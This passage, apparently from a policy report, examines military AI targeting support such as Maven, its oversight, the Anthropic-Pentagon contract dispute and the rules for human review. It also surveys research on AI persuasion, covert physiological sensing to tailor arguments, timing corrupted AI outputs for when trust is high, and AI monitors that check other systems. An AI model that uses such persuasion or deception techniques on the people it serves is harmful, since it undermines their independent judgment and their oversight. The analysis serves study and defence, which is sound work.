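### Skills, data and testing

Armed forces find it hard to keep people with technical skills, because officers usually change posts every few years and earn promotion mainly by commanding units. Cukor and O'Callaghan have retired. Summers left the corps in January 2023, and Sean Batir, who was Maven's technical chief at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, left government in 2025. Probasco recommends that promotion boards credit technical and contracting skills, and that commanders use exemptions from personnel rules for gifted officers in the middle of a project. That would help the few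 who already have the skills, but a force with tens of thousands of Maven users also needs ordinary staff officers who can tell when the software is failing.

**Commanders cannot easily question a model.** In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, contrasts AI with a conventional planning group, whose members have different expertise and check one another. An AI program may take the same factors into account, Clark says, but it is almost impossible to understand how it reached its decision.

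A commander who doesn't follow the program's internal workings can still ask useful questions, such as how often it was wrong when last tested on similar terrain and how old the records it used were. Before the Minab strike, some Central Command staff believed that Maven would flag outdated intelligence, and a technical officer who knew the system could have quickly corrected them. An explanation generated by the software would be a poor substitute for that officer's advice, since CSET warns that language models can fabricate justifications.

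Data is often split between organisations that have reasons not to share it. In April 2025, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined this problem in Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's effort to connect sensors and commanders across the services and with allies. The GAO found that the Pentagon, which had been working on this since 2019, still had no framework to guide the work and had not set concrete goals or tracked progress towards them, according to CSIS. The services were duplicating one another's efforts, restrictive rules limited data sharing, and people knew little about what others had learned from experiments.

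The last finding matters especially for the corps's methods, because 90-day experiments are of little use to a unit that never hears the results. The finding about data describes conditions in which an analyst's note on the Minab school could sit in one system while the target list came from another. O'Callaghan said on a U.S. Army War College (2026) podcast that AI depends on data and on the governance that makes it usable. For a target database, governance would include deciding who may correct a record and who must act on the correction.

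**Software that changes every 90 days is hard to test.** Traditional military testing examines a finished product. If a test takes six months and a new version arrives every three, the results apply to software that is two versions old. The programme therefore hired a company, MORSE, to test Maven continuously. This shortens the delay, but tests cover only the conditions that somebody thought to include, and soldiers were the ones who noticed the effect of the weather. Commanders also need to know whether their people are ready. CSET recommends certifying whole units regularly, which would show whether a new version had made its users faster but less careful. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has less capacity for independent checks, because Hegseth cut the staff of its operational testing office by about half in 2025.

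People may also lose skills they stop using, and some of the best evidence for this comes from medicine. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* followed experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before they began using AI. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop. In a headquarters, an analyst who has spent two years confirming yellow boxes may struggle with an unmarked image when the network fails. A Senate bill, the WARP Act, would require the Pentagon to identify the military jobs most exposed to such effects, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Regular training days without the software would be cheaper than that review and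 could start sooner.

**Control from the top can suppress useful initiative.** By 2011, US special operations and Marine units were using early Palantir software in Afghanistan and Iraq. Army headquarters had its own analysis system. King reports that over the next three years headquarters refused requests for the Palantir software from at least 17 brigades, although units that had it found it more accurate and far easier to use. Headquarters had some reason for caution, because one system is easier to secure and teach than several. But the junior units were right about this software, and the Army later adopted it.

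A shared map lets a general see the same truck as a captain, which can tempt the general to take over the captain's decision. That may be wise for a strike near a school, but if it becomes a habit, every decision has to go through one person and the captain gets no practice. Goldfarb and Lindsay's prediction that AI would make armed forces more complicated fits this record well, since each of these remedies adds people who have to agree with one another.

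### The dispute over Anthropic's terms

Supplier dependence became a public issue in early 2026. Until then, Anthropic's Claude had provided Maven's language-model functions. While renegotiating a July 2025 contract, the Pentagon asked for wording to allow "any lawful use" of the model, according to CSIS. It also wanted to remove restrictions it had previously accepted on using Claude for mass surveillance within the United States and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which requires military contractors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

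The Pentagon has a serious argument. Commanders answer to an elected government and to the law, whereas a company answers to its owners. A supplier that can restrict or alter its model might do so during a war, or dispute the meaning of its terms while military staff wait. Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that the department follows the law.

The law's lack of specificity strengthens Anthropic's argument. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas (2026) found that, apart from holding commanders responsible, the law sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain AI may be used. "Any lawful use" therefore excludes very little. Gary Corn, a former military lawyer on the staff of the country's most senior officer, described the Pentagon's approach as sprinting with scissors. A developer may also know better than its customer where a model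 is unreliable. That is a good reason to tell the customer, but it does not establish that the company should have the final word. Congress could settle the matter by writing limits into law, and the Senate's defence bill contains restrictions similar to those Anthropic wanted.

In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one supply chain risk designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

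Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department had relied on a single AI vendor and would never do so again. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide models on classified networks. Michael may have oversimplified, because the Pentagon's chief digital officer stated in a June court filing that a version of xAI's Grok had contributed to Maven workflows during the Iran war. Just Security notes that the statement was for a lawsuit against xAI, so the Pentagon had some reason to stress Grok's usefulness.

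Having several suppliers protects a force against losing one, but a staff that replaces one model with another has to repeat its tests, because different models chose civilian targets at very different rates in Drinkall's simulated crises. Anthropic's terms would not have prevented a mistake like the one at Minab, because they restricted fully autonomous weapons and Maven is not a fully autonomous weapon.

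### NATO and what allies must share

NATO bought Maven from Palantir in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs its military operations. The purchase took about six months, which is very fast for the alliance. Some allies had already used the system in a 2023 exercise with the 18th Airborne Corps. According to CSET, they were able to take part because Maven can limit what each user sees based on role and security clearance.

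The same feature means two allies looking at one map may have different evidence. An American analyst might see the label "launcher", the satellite image and an intercepted call, while a Belgian colleague sees only the label. If a Belgian aircraft carries out the strike, Belgian officers will answer for a decision they could not check. Allies therefore need to share enough evidence for each to identify a target independently, or at least share the error rates of the software that labelled it. They also need common no-strike lists and a quick way to pass on corrections.

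National rules differ as well. According to War on the Rocks, a British legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. A target nominated by an American system still has to pass both reviews before a British aircraft acts on it, and a faster nomination does not shorten either review. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* recommends that allies align their policies and procedures as well as their systems, partly to avoid striking the same target twice. It also recommends delegating more authority to junior commanders. One European general told the researchers of wanting to identify 3,000 targets a day.

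European forces that rely on American models depend on the US government as well as on the vendor. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic withdrew them from all users until July. An ally that had planned around either model would have lost access to it through no fault of its own.

### What the rules require of a person

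The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, which the Pentagon last updated in 2023. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that it leaves out the software that now matters most, because a program that drafts a target list influences the final choice but does not make it.

They are right about the directive, but targeting is still regulated. The US targeting manual requires target validation, legal advice and a commander's approval whatever tools the staff uses. These rules leave a gap when software has done the earlier work, because they do not require the reviewer to have evidence from outside the system or a minimum amount of time.

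| Rule or proposal | Does it cover decision support? | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | No | Weapons that allow appropriate human judgment | In force in the US military |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Yes | Training against automation bias, clearly defined uses, testing throughout a system's life | Voluntary |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Hardly | Still under negotiation | No treaty |
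| Senate defence bill, 2026 | Yes, for AI in targeting | "Ultimate human responsibility", realistic tests, a record of failures | Proposed |
| House defence bill, 2026 | Yes | A revised directive that covers planning and target development | Proposed |

The United States launched the Political Declaration, and more than 50 governments have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The declaration describes the right problems in some detail, but nobody checks whether governments do what they promised.

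States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The talks work by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. A system like Maven is mostly outside the talks because a person still gives the order to strike. Campaigners have begun to widen the debate. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) draws on the group's decade of work on autonomous weapons and its research into the automated tools that Israel has used in Gaza. Campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", but Just Security points out that none of the recent Senate bills fully defines it.

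Chinese military writers describe a coming "intelligentised" form of war, in which militaries use AI throughout intelligence, planning and weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper said that such war was on the horizon. China publishes much less of its doctrine than the United States does, so outsiders rely on official papers and officers' articles, which may describe hopes more than practice. The Chinese army's newspapers have complained for years of the "five incapables", meaning commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their orders, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Software that recommends actions might help such commanders, but it would also let superiors supervise them more closely, and they might then never learn to decide for themselves. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, China has favoured banning only a narrowly defined class of weapons, such as those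 that nobody can stop once they are running. Such a ban would not cover China's decision-support software. In November 2024, however, the Chinese and American presidents agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Senior officials in Washington publicly agree that a person must decide. Vice President Vance told Air Force graduates that military personnel must keep the final say on targets, according to Defense Daily's *Military Personnel Must Retain Targeting Decision Go Or No Go, Vance Says*. At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses doubted whether human approval alone would keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

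The hearing added more pressure than evidence. The official notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or a company that builds these systems, and the commission cannot pass legislation. A week later, Democratic lawmakers complained to defence officials that the department had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, according to *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026).

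The defence bills are more likely to change practice. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate had failed to open debate on its own, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House version would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents but would also create a framework for deploying new models faster, as MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes. None of the proposals deals with the pace of operations, according to Just Security, or states how much time a reviewer needs.

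### Proposals and their cost in time

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want an operator to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle. If each review took ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets once would occupy 14 people for a 12-hour shift, and checking them at all six stages of the Air Force's cycle would occupy 84. A large headquarters could find 14 reviewers, and perhaps 84, for the first day of a planned war. But it could not apply the same rule to a launcher that will drive away in five minutes, because even one review would take ten.

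In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, retired Lieutenant General David Deptula doubts that safeguards developed for counter-insurgency would be useful in a war with a country like China, which would be much faster and larger. That is a good argument against requiring the same review everywhere, but a weaker one for skipping review of fixed sites, which staffs can check in peacetime. Another retired general, Bill Bender, supports oversight by Congress but worries that restrictions will remain after better software has made them unnecessary. Tying restrictions to measured error rates would avoid this, because they would loosen when the software passed the test. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill includes such a condition. It would let the defence secretary waive its limits on autonomous weapons only in extraordinary circumstances, and only if the system's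 error rate was no higher than that of trained people.

CSET recommends that commanders specify when, where and in what context staff may use a system. These limits add little delay during an operation, because commanders set them beforehand. A commander could, for example, allow automatic labels over desert but not over towns until somebody has tested them there. But wars start in unexpected places. In the snow of Ukraine in 2022, a strict limit would have barred the corps from using Maven's algorithms just as it needed them. A better rule for such a case might let the software direct analysts to possible tanks, but require the analysts to identify each one without seeing the software's label.

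CSET also proposes a responsible-AI officer in each unit, modelled on the officers who run safety programmes. This person would teach others how the system fails, pass on news from other units and report incidents. Such an officer could have told Central Command's staff what Maven did not check, and the post would add almost no time per target. But a specialist without authority is easy to leave out, as the civilian-harm team was before the strikes on Iran. The officer would be more effective with the power to suspend a faulty tool until a commander overruled the decision in writing.

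Incident reports are written after the event, so they do not slow a strike either. But people report only the errors they notice and are willing to admit. American aviation partly solved the problem of reluctance to admit errors by having pilots report mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The military could likewise separate reporting from discipline. Most of the Senate proposals focus on technical failures, and Just Security found that few specifically require reports of civilian harm or of people relying too much on a system. Under a narrow definition, the Minab strike might not count as an AI incident, since Maven appears to have ranked the site correctly according to the record it had.

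The most ambitious proposal is to redesign oversight around AI. An article in War on the Rocks argues that Western forces cannot target at machine speed while keeping their current form of review. A second AI system could check every recommendation for legal, ethical and strategic problems before a person sees it. If, for example, it flagged 50 of 1,000 targets and people reviewed only those, ten reviewers working a 12-hour shift would have 144 minutes for each target, compared with about seven minutes if they reviewed all 1,000.

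The critic would need evidence that the system it was checking had not used. At Minab, a critic that read the same database would have found the same "IRGC facility" entry and raised no objection, whereas one that searched recent images and business listings might have found the school. Even then, the other 950 targets would go forward with hardly any human review. A force would have to know how many bad targets the critic misses before deciding whether so little review was acceptable.

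## Experiments on models of human thought and on machine persuasion

A targeting display that doesn't adapt to its operator sends the same alerts to a fresh analyst as to one in the eleventh hour of a shift. Adaptive software could hold back routine alerts when the analyst was overloaded, or ask for a second look after she had confirmed 200 boxes in a row. To do either, it would need running estimates of her attention, workload, trust in the machine and likely next choice.

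DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, funds research on such estimates. DARPA's *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams* describes a programme to build machines that infer what their human partners want and know, and predict what they will need. In April, the software company CoVar (2026) announced a DARPA contract to model the traits of individual decision-makers, so that an AI system can fit its advice to the person receiving it. CoVar hopes this will build trust and speed up the adoption of AI. This goal differs from calibrated reliance, because a program that learns to win a commander's trust may also win it when its advice is wrong.

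Brain signals can contain information that an operator's answers do not. In the drone experiment by Baker and colleagues, when the fast assistant was wrong, participants identified the object correctly 50% of the time, while a program using only their brain recordings did so 70% of the time. But the researchers analysed the recordings after the sessions, and a command post would need the result within a second or two.

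### When a person is easiest to mislead

If an estimate of what an analyst saw differs from her answer, that is a good reason to ask a colleague to check. An intruder with access to these estimates would learn when a false label is most likely to be accepted.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems*, simulated attackers who corrupt an AI system's output while a person decides whether to follow it. More frequent attacks did not always do more damage, because obvious errors made the simulated user stop relying on the system, and the attacker then lost influence. Fewer errors did more harm when they came when trust was high. No real people took part, so the result depends on the rules the researchers wrote for gaining and losing trust. They also searched 9,275 papers on attacks against AI and found only nine that dealt seriously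 with the human user.

In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear virtual-reality headsets and each hold four conversations with a chatbot that argued against one of their opinions, on subjects such as education or social media. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received the person's heart rate and pupil size after each turn, with instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone. Participants learned about the sensing only halfway through.

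Before participants were informed, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with the sensor data and 2.33 without it. Over the whole experiment, participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without. After they were informed, the difference in ratings shrank to 0.33 points, which could be due to chance. However, the informed conversations always came second, so fatigue or familiarity may explain part of the change.

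A larger weakness is that when Wei and colleagues withheld the sensor data, they also withheld the instructions to infer the person's state, so the instructions may explain part of the effect. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the data, and a more assertive chatbot might persuade better even without heart-rate data. Giving the chatbot the same instructions but another person's heart rate would have separated these explanations.

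### Centaur and its critics

The broadest attempt to predict people's choices is Centaur, a model that Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Nature, 2025). They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on about 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. The tasks included choosing between slot machines or lotteries, remembering letters, and learning to predict the weather from cards. The researchers wrote out every experiment in plain English and trained the model to predict only what the participants did.

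They then tested the model on people whose choices it had not seen. For each choice, they took the probability p that the model had given to the option the person picked, and averaged −ln(p) over all choices. Lower scores are better, and converting them back into probabilities makes them easier to read.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
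| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Familiar task with a different number of options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training | 19% | 15% | None available |

Each percentage is the typical probability that a model gave to the choice a person made. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers could compare them. The usual gain, from 57% to 64%, is useful, but the predictions are still far from certain. Centaur had also seen each person's earlier choices in the same experiment, whereas an opponent may have no record of an officer's decisions.

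Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether the model understands the experiments it seems to understand. They replaced the instructions for the four tasks on which it did best with an instruction to answer "J" every time. A model that understood this instruction would have answered "J" and so predicted the original participants' choices badly. Centaur still predicted those choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks, and on two of them it did so even when Liu and Ding removed everything except the sequence of choices.

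Centaur did better with the real instructions, so it was using them to some extent. It is also reasonable to predict people partly from their habits, such as a tendency to repeat the last choice. But if the participants had really been ordered to press J, most would have done so, and Centaur's predictions would have been wrong. A model like this might predict an analyst's next routine approval fairly well but fail to predict her response to new rules of engagement.

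Other critics dispute the conclusions Binz and colleagues draw from the results. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. Another critique, also titled *Centaur*, adds that the model lacks basic human limits and behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. The lack of a mechanism matters even to military users, who may care more about the forecasts, because without one nobody can work out in advance where the forecasts will fail. An opponent in war has every reason to create situations that were not in the training data.

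### Simulating a particular person

Centaur has no information about a participant's background. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) instead built simulations of 1,052 named American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each participant for about two hours about their life and opinions. A language model then used the transcript to answer survey questions as that person would.

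The first version, from 2024, became known for finding that the simulations matched people's answers 85% as accurately as people repeated their own answers two weeks later. Park and colleagues have since revised the work with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Their simulations now match 69.4% of people's answers to a long-running social survey when they use the interview, and 72.8% when they also use other survey answers. The participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers.

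On the scale that produced the 85%, the best new simulations score about 92%. But always guessing the most common answer would score about 75%, because on many questions most people give the same answer. The interviews did not improve the simulations of economic games played for real money, in which the simulated people behaved more rationally than the real ones. These games resemble military decisions more than the survey does, because the players' choices had consequences.

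Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the method a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built simulations from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. The simulations scored 0.748 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Simulations that used only facts such as age, sex and politics scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629.

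The correlation between the simulated and the real answers averaged 0.20, so the simulations accounted for about 4% of the variation between people. They also relied on stereotypes. The two sets of results differ partly because the social survey covers religion, family and politics, which people had already discussed in their interviews, while most of Peng's questions covered unfamiliar topics. The newer model may also explain some of the gap. An opponent trying to predict what a colonel will do in a new kind of crisis faces a problem more like Peng's.

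Groups are somewhat easier to predict than individuals. The system in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) got the direction of differences between groups right about 84% of the time, compared with 77% for a statistical model based on demographics. On unseen questions from familiar surveys, about 4.5% of its simulated answers would have had to change to match the real distribution. Using the national result for every group would have required changing 5.6%. That gain of about one percentage point might help someone testing messages for a whole population, but would be of little use against one headquarters.

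### Models of foreign leaders

Intelligence agencies have long tried to predict what leaders will do, and some now use software to help. According to *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (The Star, 2025), reprinted from the New York Times, the CIA has a tool that lets its analysts question virtual presidents and prime ministers. The agency's chief technology officer praised how quickly and cheaply it had gone into use.

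DARPA's project is more ambitious. An early notice, *Theory of Mind*, asked for ways to predict adversaries' behaviour so that officials could choose how to deter or encourage particular actions. The Sociable reported that the agency soon renamed the programme. DARPA's *Kallisti* (2025) asks for algorithms that estimate what an opponent believes about the situation, which risks and rewards matter to him, and how he plans to get what he wants. Officials would then test courses of action against the model in a simulation. The programme is to last 30 months, and teams must meet set targets at each stage to continue.

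Neither agency appears to have released an accuracy figure, and a convincing one would be hard to produce. Suppose a model forecasts which of two options a leader will choose in ten crises and gets eight right. Coin tosses would do at least as well about 5% of the time, so an agency with 20 models that were only guessing could expect about one of them to look impressive. Few leaders face ten comparable crises. Leaders also won't give a foreign intelligence service a two-hour interview, and much of what they say in public is meant to mislead.

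Svitlana Volkova, who leads AI work at the defence research company Aptima, said in *Cognitive Warfare and the Modeling of Human Behavior* that language models alone are "not sufficient to model human behavior", and called the validation of such simulations "totally understudied". She favours combining language models with agents that have memories and learn from experience, though these also need validation.

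A virtual president may still be useful if an analyst treats its answers as possible reactions to investigate. But a fluent answer in the leader's own style could lead the analyst to mistake a guess for intelligence, much as persuasive explanations made Marusich's volunteers more willing to accept predictions.

### Persuasion without a model of the person

An opponent may be able to influence an officer without predicting him, if a machine can argue well with anybody. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested machine persuasion on 76,977 people in Britain. The participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models that argued for a set position, and rated the statement again.

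The models moved opinions by an average of 8.3 points compared with a control group when told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. The researchers also made a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one by having it draft several replies and choosing the one most likely to change the person's mind. Restricting access to the largest models would therefore not keep persuasive AI away from an opponent.

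A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared machines with skilled people. The human side included world champion debaters and professional canvassers, with prizes of up to £1,000. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
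|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

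False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. In the 2025 trials, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Checking 37 claims at a minute each would take more than twice as long as the typical conversation. A staff officer who argues with a planning assistant, like a reviewer with too many nominations, has too little time to check everything. Limiting the length and speed of the assistant's replies would probably reduce its influence, but would also remove information that a good assistant should provide.

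*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined earlier experiments and found insufficient evidence of an overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people. The 2026 trial is better evidence about current systems because it used newer models with a strategy already known to work and compared them with people under the same conditions.

Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 trials, between 36% and 42% of it remained after a month. In the 2026 trials, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When people could give a bonus to charity, AI also raised 15 pence more per £1 than the canvassers did, but a new request four and a half months later showed no clear difference. The fading matters more to somebody trying to turn a population against a war, who would have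 to keep repeating the message, than to somebody who wants an officer to approve one strike and needs the effect to last a few minutes.

### How much personal tailoring adds

In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models information about the person, such as their starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions their age, gender and party. Tailoring the conversation this way increased the shift in opinion by 0.43 points on average, and no method of tailoring added more than one point. Instructing the models to use facts added 2.29 points. Each extra claim in a conversation was associated with a shift of about 0.3 points, so tailoring had roughly the same effect as one or two more claims.

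*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) is often cited for the opposite conclusion. In this trial, 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents had personal information about them. When GPT-4 had that information, the odds of people agreeing more with their opponent were 81.7% higher than with a human opponent. If 30% of people moved towards a human opponent's view, about 44% would move towards GPT-4's.

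The 81.7% increase in the odds is for tailored GPT-4 relative to human debaters, so it includes any effect GPT-4 has without tailoring. Untailored GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.3%, which could be chance. Dividing the first odds ratio by the second (1.817 by 1.213) suggests that tailoring raised the odds by about half. That estimate is very uncertain because each condition had only 150 debates, and small trials that produce a clear result tend to exaggerate the effect.

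The designs differ in another way that probably matters. Hackenburg's models were already supplying many facts, and even an untailored model can respond to what the person has just said in a conversation, so a profile adds little. Tailoring may matter more when the message is short or the person cannot reply. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for donations and found that personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other. In both studies, messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. An opponent who steals an outdated or mistaken profile of an officer might therefore do better with a generic message.

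These trials tailored messages to fairly stable facts about people, whereas Wei and colleagues gave their chatbot signals that changed from minute to minute. The small effect in Hackenburg's trials does not rule out a larger one from tailoring messages to an analyst's exhaustion, but the evidence for a larger effect is still one experiment with 24 people.

### Officers, opponents and real decisions

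None of the persuasion trials tested military officers at work. The participants were mostly online volunteers giving opinions on public policy, and the largest stake was a £1 bonus. An officer considering a strike can check an argument against colleagues, sensors and orders, and a mistake may end the officer's career or kill someone. The West Point cadets were less easily misled than civilians, but their adviser only named an aircraft and did not argue when the cadets disagreed.

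The participants also faced no enemy. In a war, an opponent would first have to breach a military network or corrupt the data that an assistant uses. Staff might notice, warn others and stop trusting the source. That would protect them from false advice, but they might also stop using good advice from the same system, which could help the opponent just as much.

An armed force could measure some of this in an exercise where officers work with an assistant that sometimes argues for a plan the organisers know to be unlawful or unworkable. For half of the officers, the assistant would also receive estimates of their workload. Wrong advice changed a cadet's answer about 8% of the time. If officers accepted bad plans at that rate, the organisers would need about 250 decisions on bad plans in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 16%, and more if each officer made several of these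 decisions.

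## Cognitive warfare: what doctrine claims and what has been observed

Cognitive warfare covers any means of degrading how an opponent's people think and decide, such as using a planning assistant to argue officers into a bad plan. Investigators have documented many attempts at it, but there is far less evidence that the attempts changed anyone's decisions.

### From NATO studies to an approved concept

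In *Cognitive Warfare 2026*, Giordano (2026) recalls working on NATO's first studies of cognitive warfare from 2018. The subject drew wider attention in 2020, when an innovation hub at Allied Command Transformation, the NATO headquarters that prepares for future wars, began working on it. François du Cluzel, a French officer who wrote the hub's early papers, suggested adding a "human domain" to land, sea, air, space and cyber. France hosted NATO's first scientific meeting on cognitive warfare in June 2021, and the cognitive scientist Bernard Claverie edited the proceedings with du Cluzel and two others.

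NATO's *Cognitive Warfare*, a 2025 report from the alliance's chief scientist, lists 20 research projects, only six of which are open to the public. Allied Command Transformation has also written a formal Cognitive Warfare Concept, which NATO has approved, according to Small Wars Journal. But NATO has not adopted du Cluzel's proposed sixth domain, and the chief scientist instead holds that operations in every domain affect cognition.

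The United States has made less progress. According to three retired officers in Small Wars Journal's *Cognitive Warfare* (2026), Congress complained that the Pentagon often conflated cognitive warfare with information warfare, cyberwarfare and influence operations. Congress ordered the department to produce a definition by 31 March 2026. The researcher Robert Green wrote that September, in Small Wars Journal's *Cognitive Warfare Runs on Data* (2026), that the deadline had passed without a public definition. In the week of the deadline, The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office was already starting an initiative to wage cognitive warfare.

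### What is meant to be different about it

NATO describes psychological operations as planned communication with approved audiences to influence what they think and do. Advocates of cognitive warfare agree that it is broader than psychological operations but disagree about what it adds.

Du Cluzel answered that psychological operations change what people think, while cognitive warfare changes how they reason. In *Assessing “Cognitive Warfare”* (Irregular Warfare Initiative, 2025), Frank Hoffman, a retired scholar at the US National Defense University, doubts that this distinction is valid or useful. A forged message that convinces analysts that someone has tampered with their satellite images gives them a false belief and also changes how they reason about every later image.

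NATO's chief scientist writes that cognitive warfare can use any means, need not target a specific audience, and may be waged by people who do not know what behaviour will result. Green argues almost the opposite, that cognitive warfare differs from propaganda in its precision, because personal data let an attacker send each person a different message. NATO's version also makes failure hard to recognise, since there is no standard for judging a campaign that has no chosen audience and no intended result.

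In *Cognitive Warfare*, Rushing, Hersch and Xu (2026) offer a definition that is easier to test, describing a contest in which each side tries to disrupt the other's OODA loop and protect its own. Acute effects appear within minutes to days, as slower decisions or more errors. Chronic effects build up over weeks to years and change whom people trust. An attacker succeeds only if the target's decisions get worse, so counts of views and shares are not enough to show success. The paper explains what to measure, but its case study is notional, so it does not include measurements from a real campaign.

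Tanna Krewson, the architect of NATO's concept, defines cognitive warfare in *The Brain Is Both the Target and the Weapon* (2025) as the deliberate targeting of "human and machine cognition". Including machines matters to any staff that uses software like Maven, but it also broadens the term to cover jamming and hacking, which already have their own names.

### Chinese writing on the cognitive domain

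Chinese military authors were discussing the cognitive domain by 2002 and wrote much more about it from 2014, according to Hoffman. In 2017 Major General He Fuchu predicted that the human brain would become "a new combat space". The Jamestown Foundation's *Cognitive Domain Operations* explains that Chinese theorists call the goal "mind superiority" (*zhinaoquan*) and present it as the next step after superiority at sea, in the air and in information.

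Some of this writing is about commanders and their staffs. Three Chinese authors whom Hoffman quotes propose using fear, anxiety and suspicion to make an enemy force distrust itself and doubt its decisions. Another author accepts that an army must still destroy command centres and early-warning systems, and proposes combining these strikes with cognitive operations.

More recent authors discuss "cognitive modelling", which would simulate how a particular target takes in a message and what it does next. *Winning Without Fighting, Revisited* (Landoni, 2026) also describes Chinese military research on steering drones with brain signals and on implants in primates. But it repeats a warning from RAND, an American research institute, that China's abilities in cognitive modelling are uncertain and may be limited. Western models such as Centaur are also limited, because they predict familiar choices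 much better than new ones.

Hoffman and Landoni quote the most ambitious passages, which may not be typical. Takagi (2026), in *How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan*, analysed essays on military theory from 2023 and 2024 in the Chinese army's newspaper. Most of the uses of AI they discussed were practical, such as situational awareness, decision support and unmanned weapons. The cognitive operations they covered were mainly mass persuasion. Takagi concludes that direct manipulation of senior decision-makers remains "largely theoretical". His survey is the better guide to what Chinese officers write about most, though published essays reveal little about secret programmes.

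### Two routes to a military decision

Suppose an opponent wants a staff to strike the wrong truck, or to leave the right one alone.

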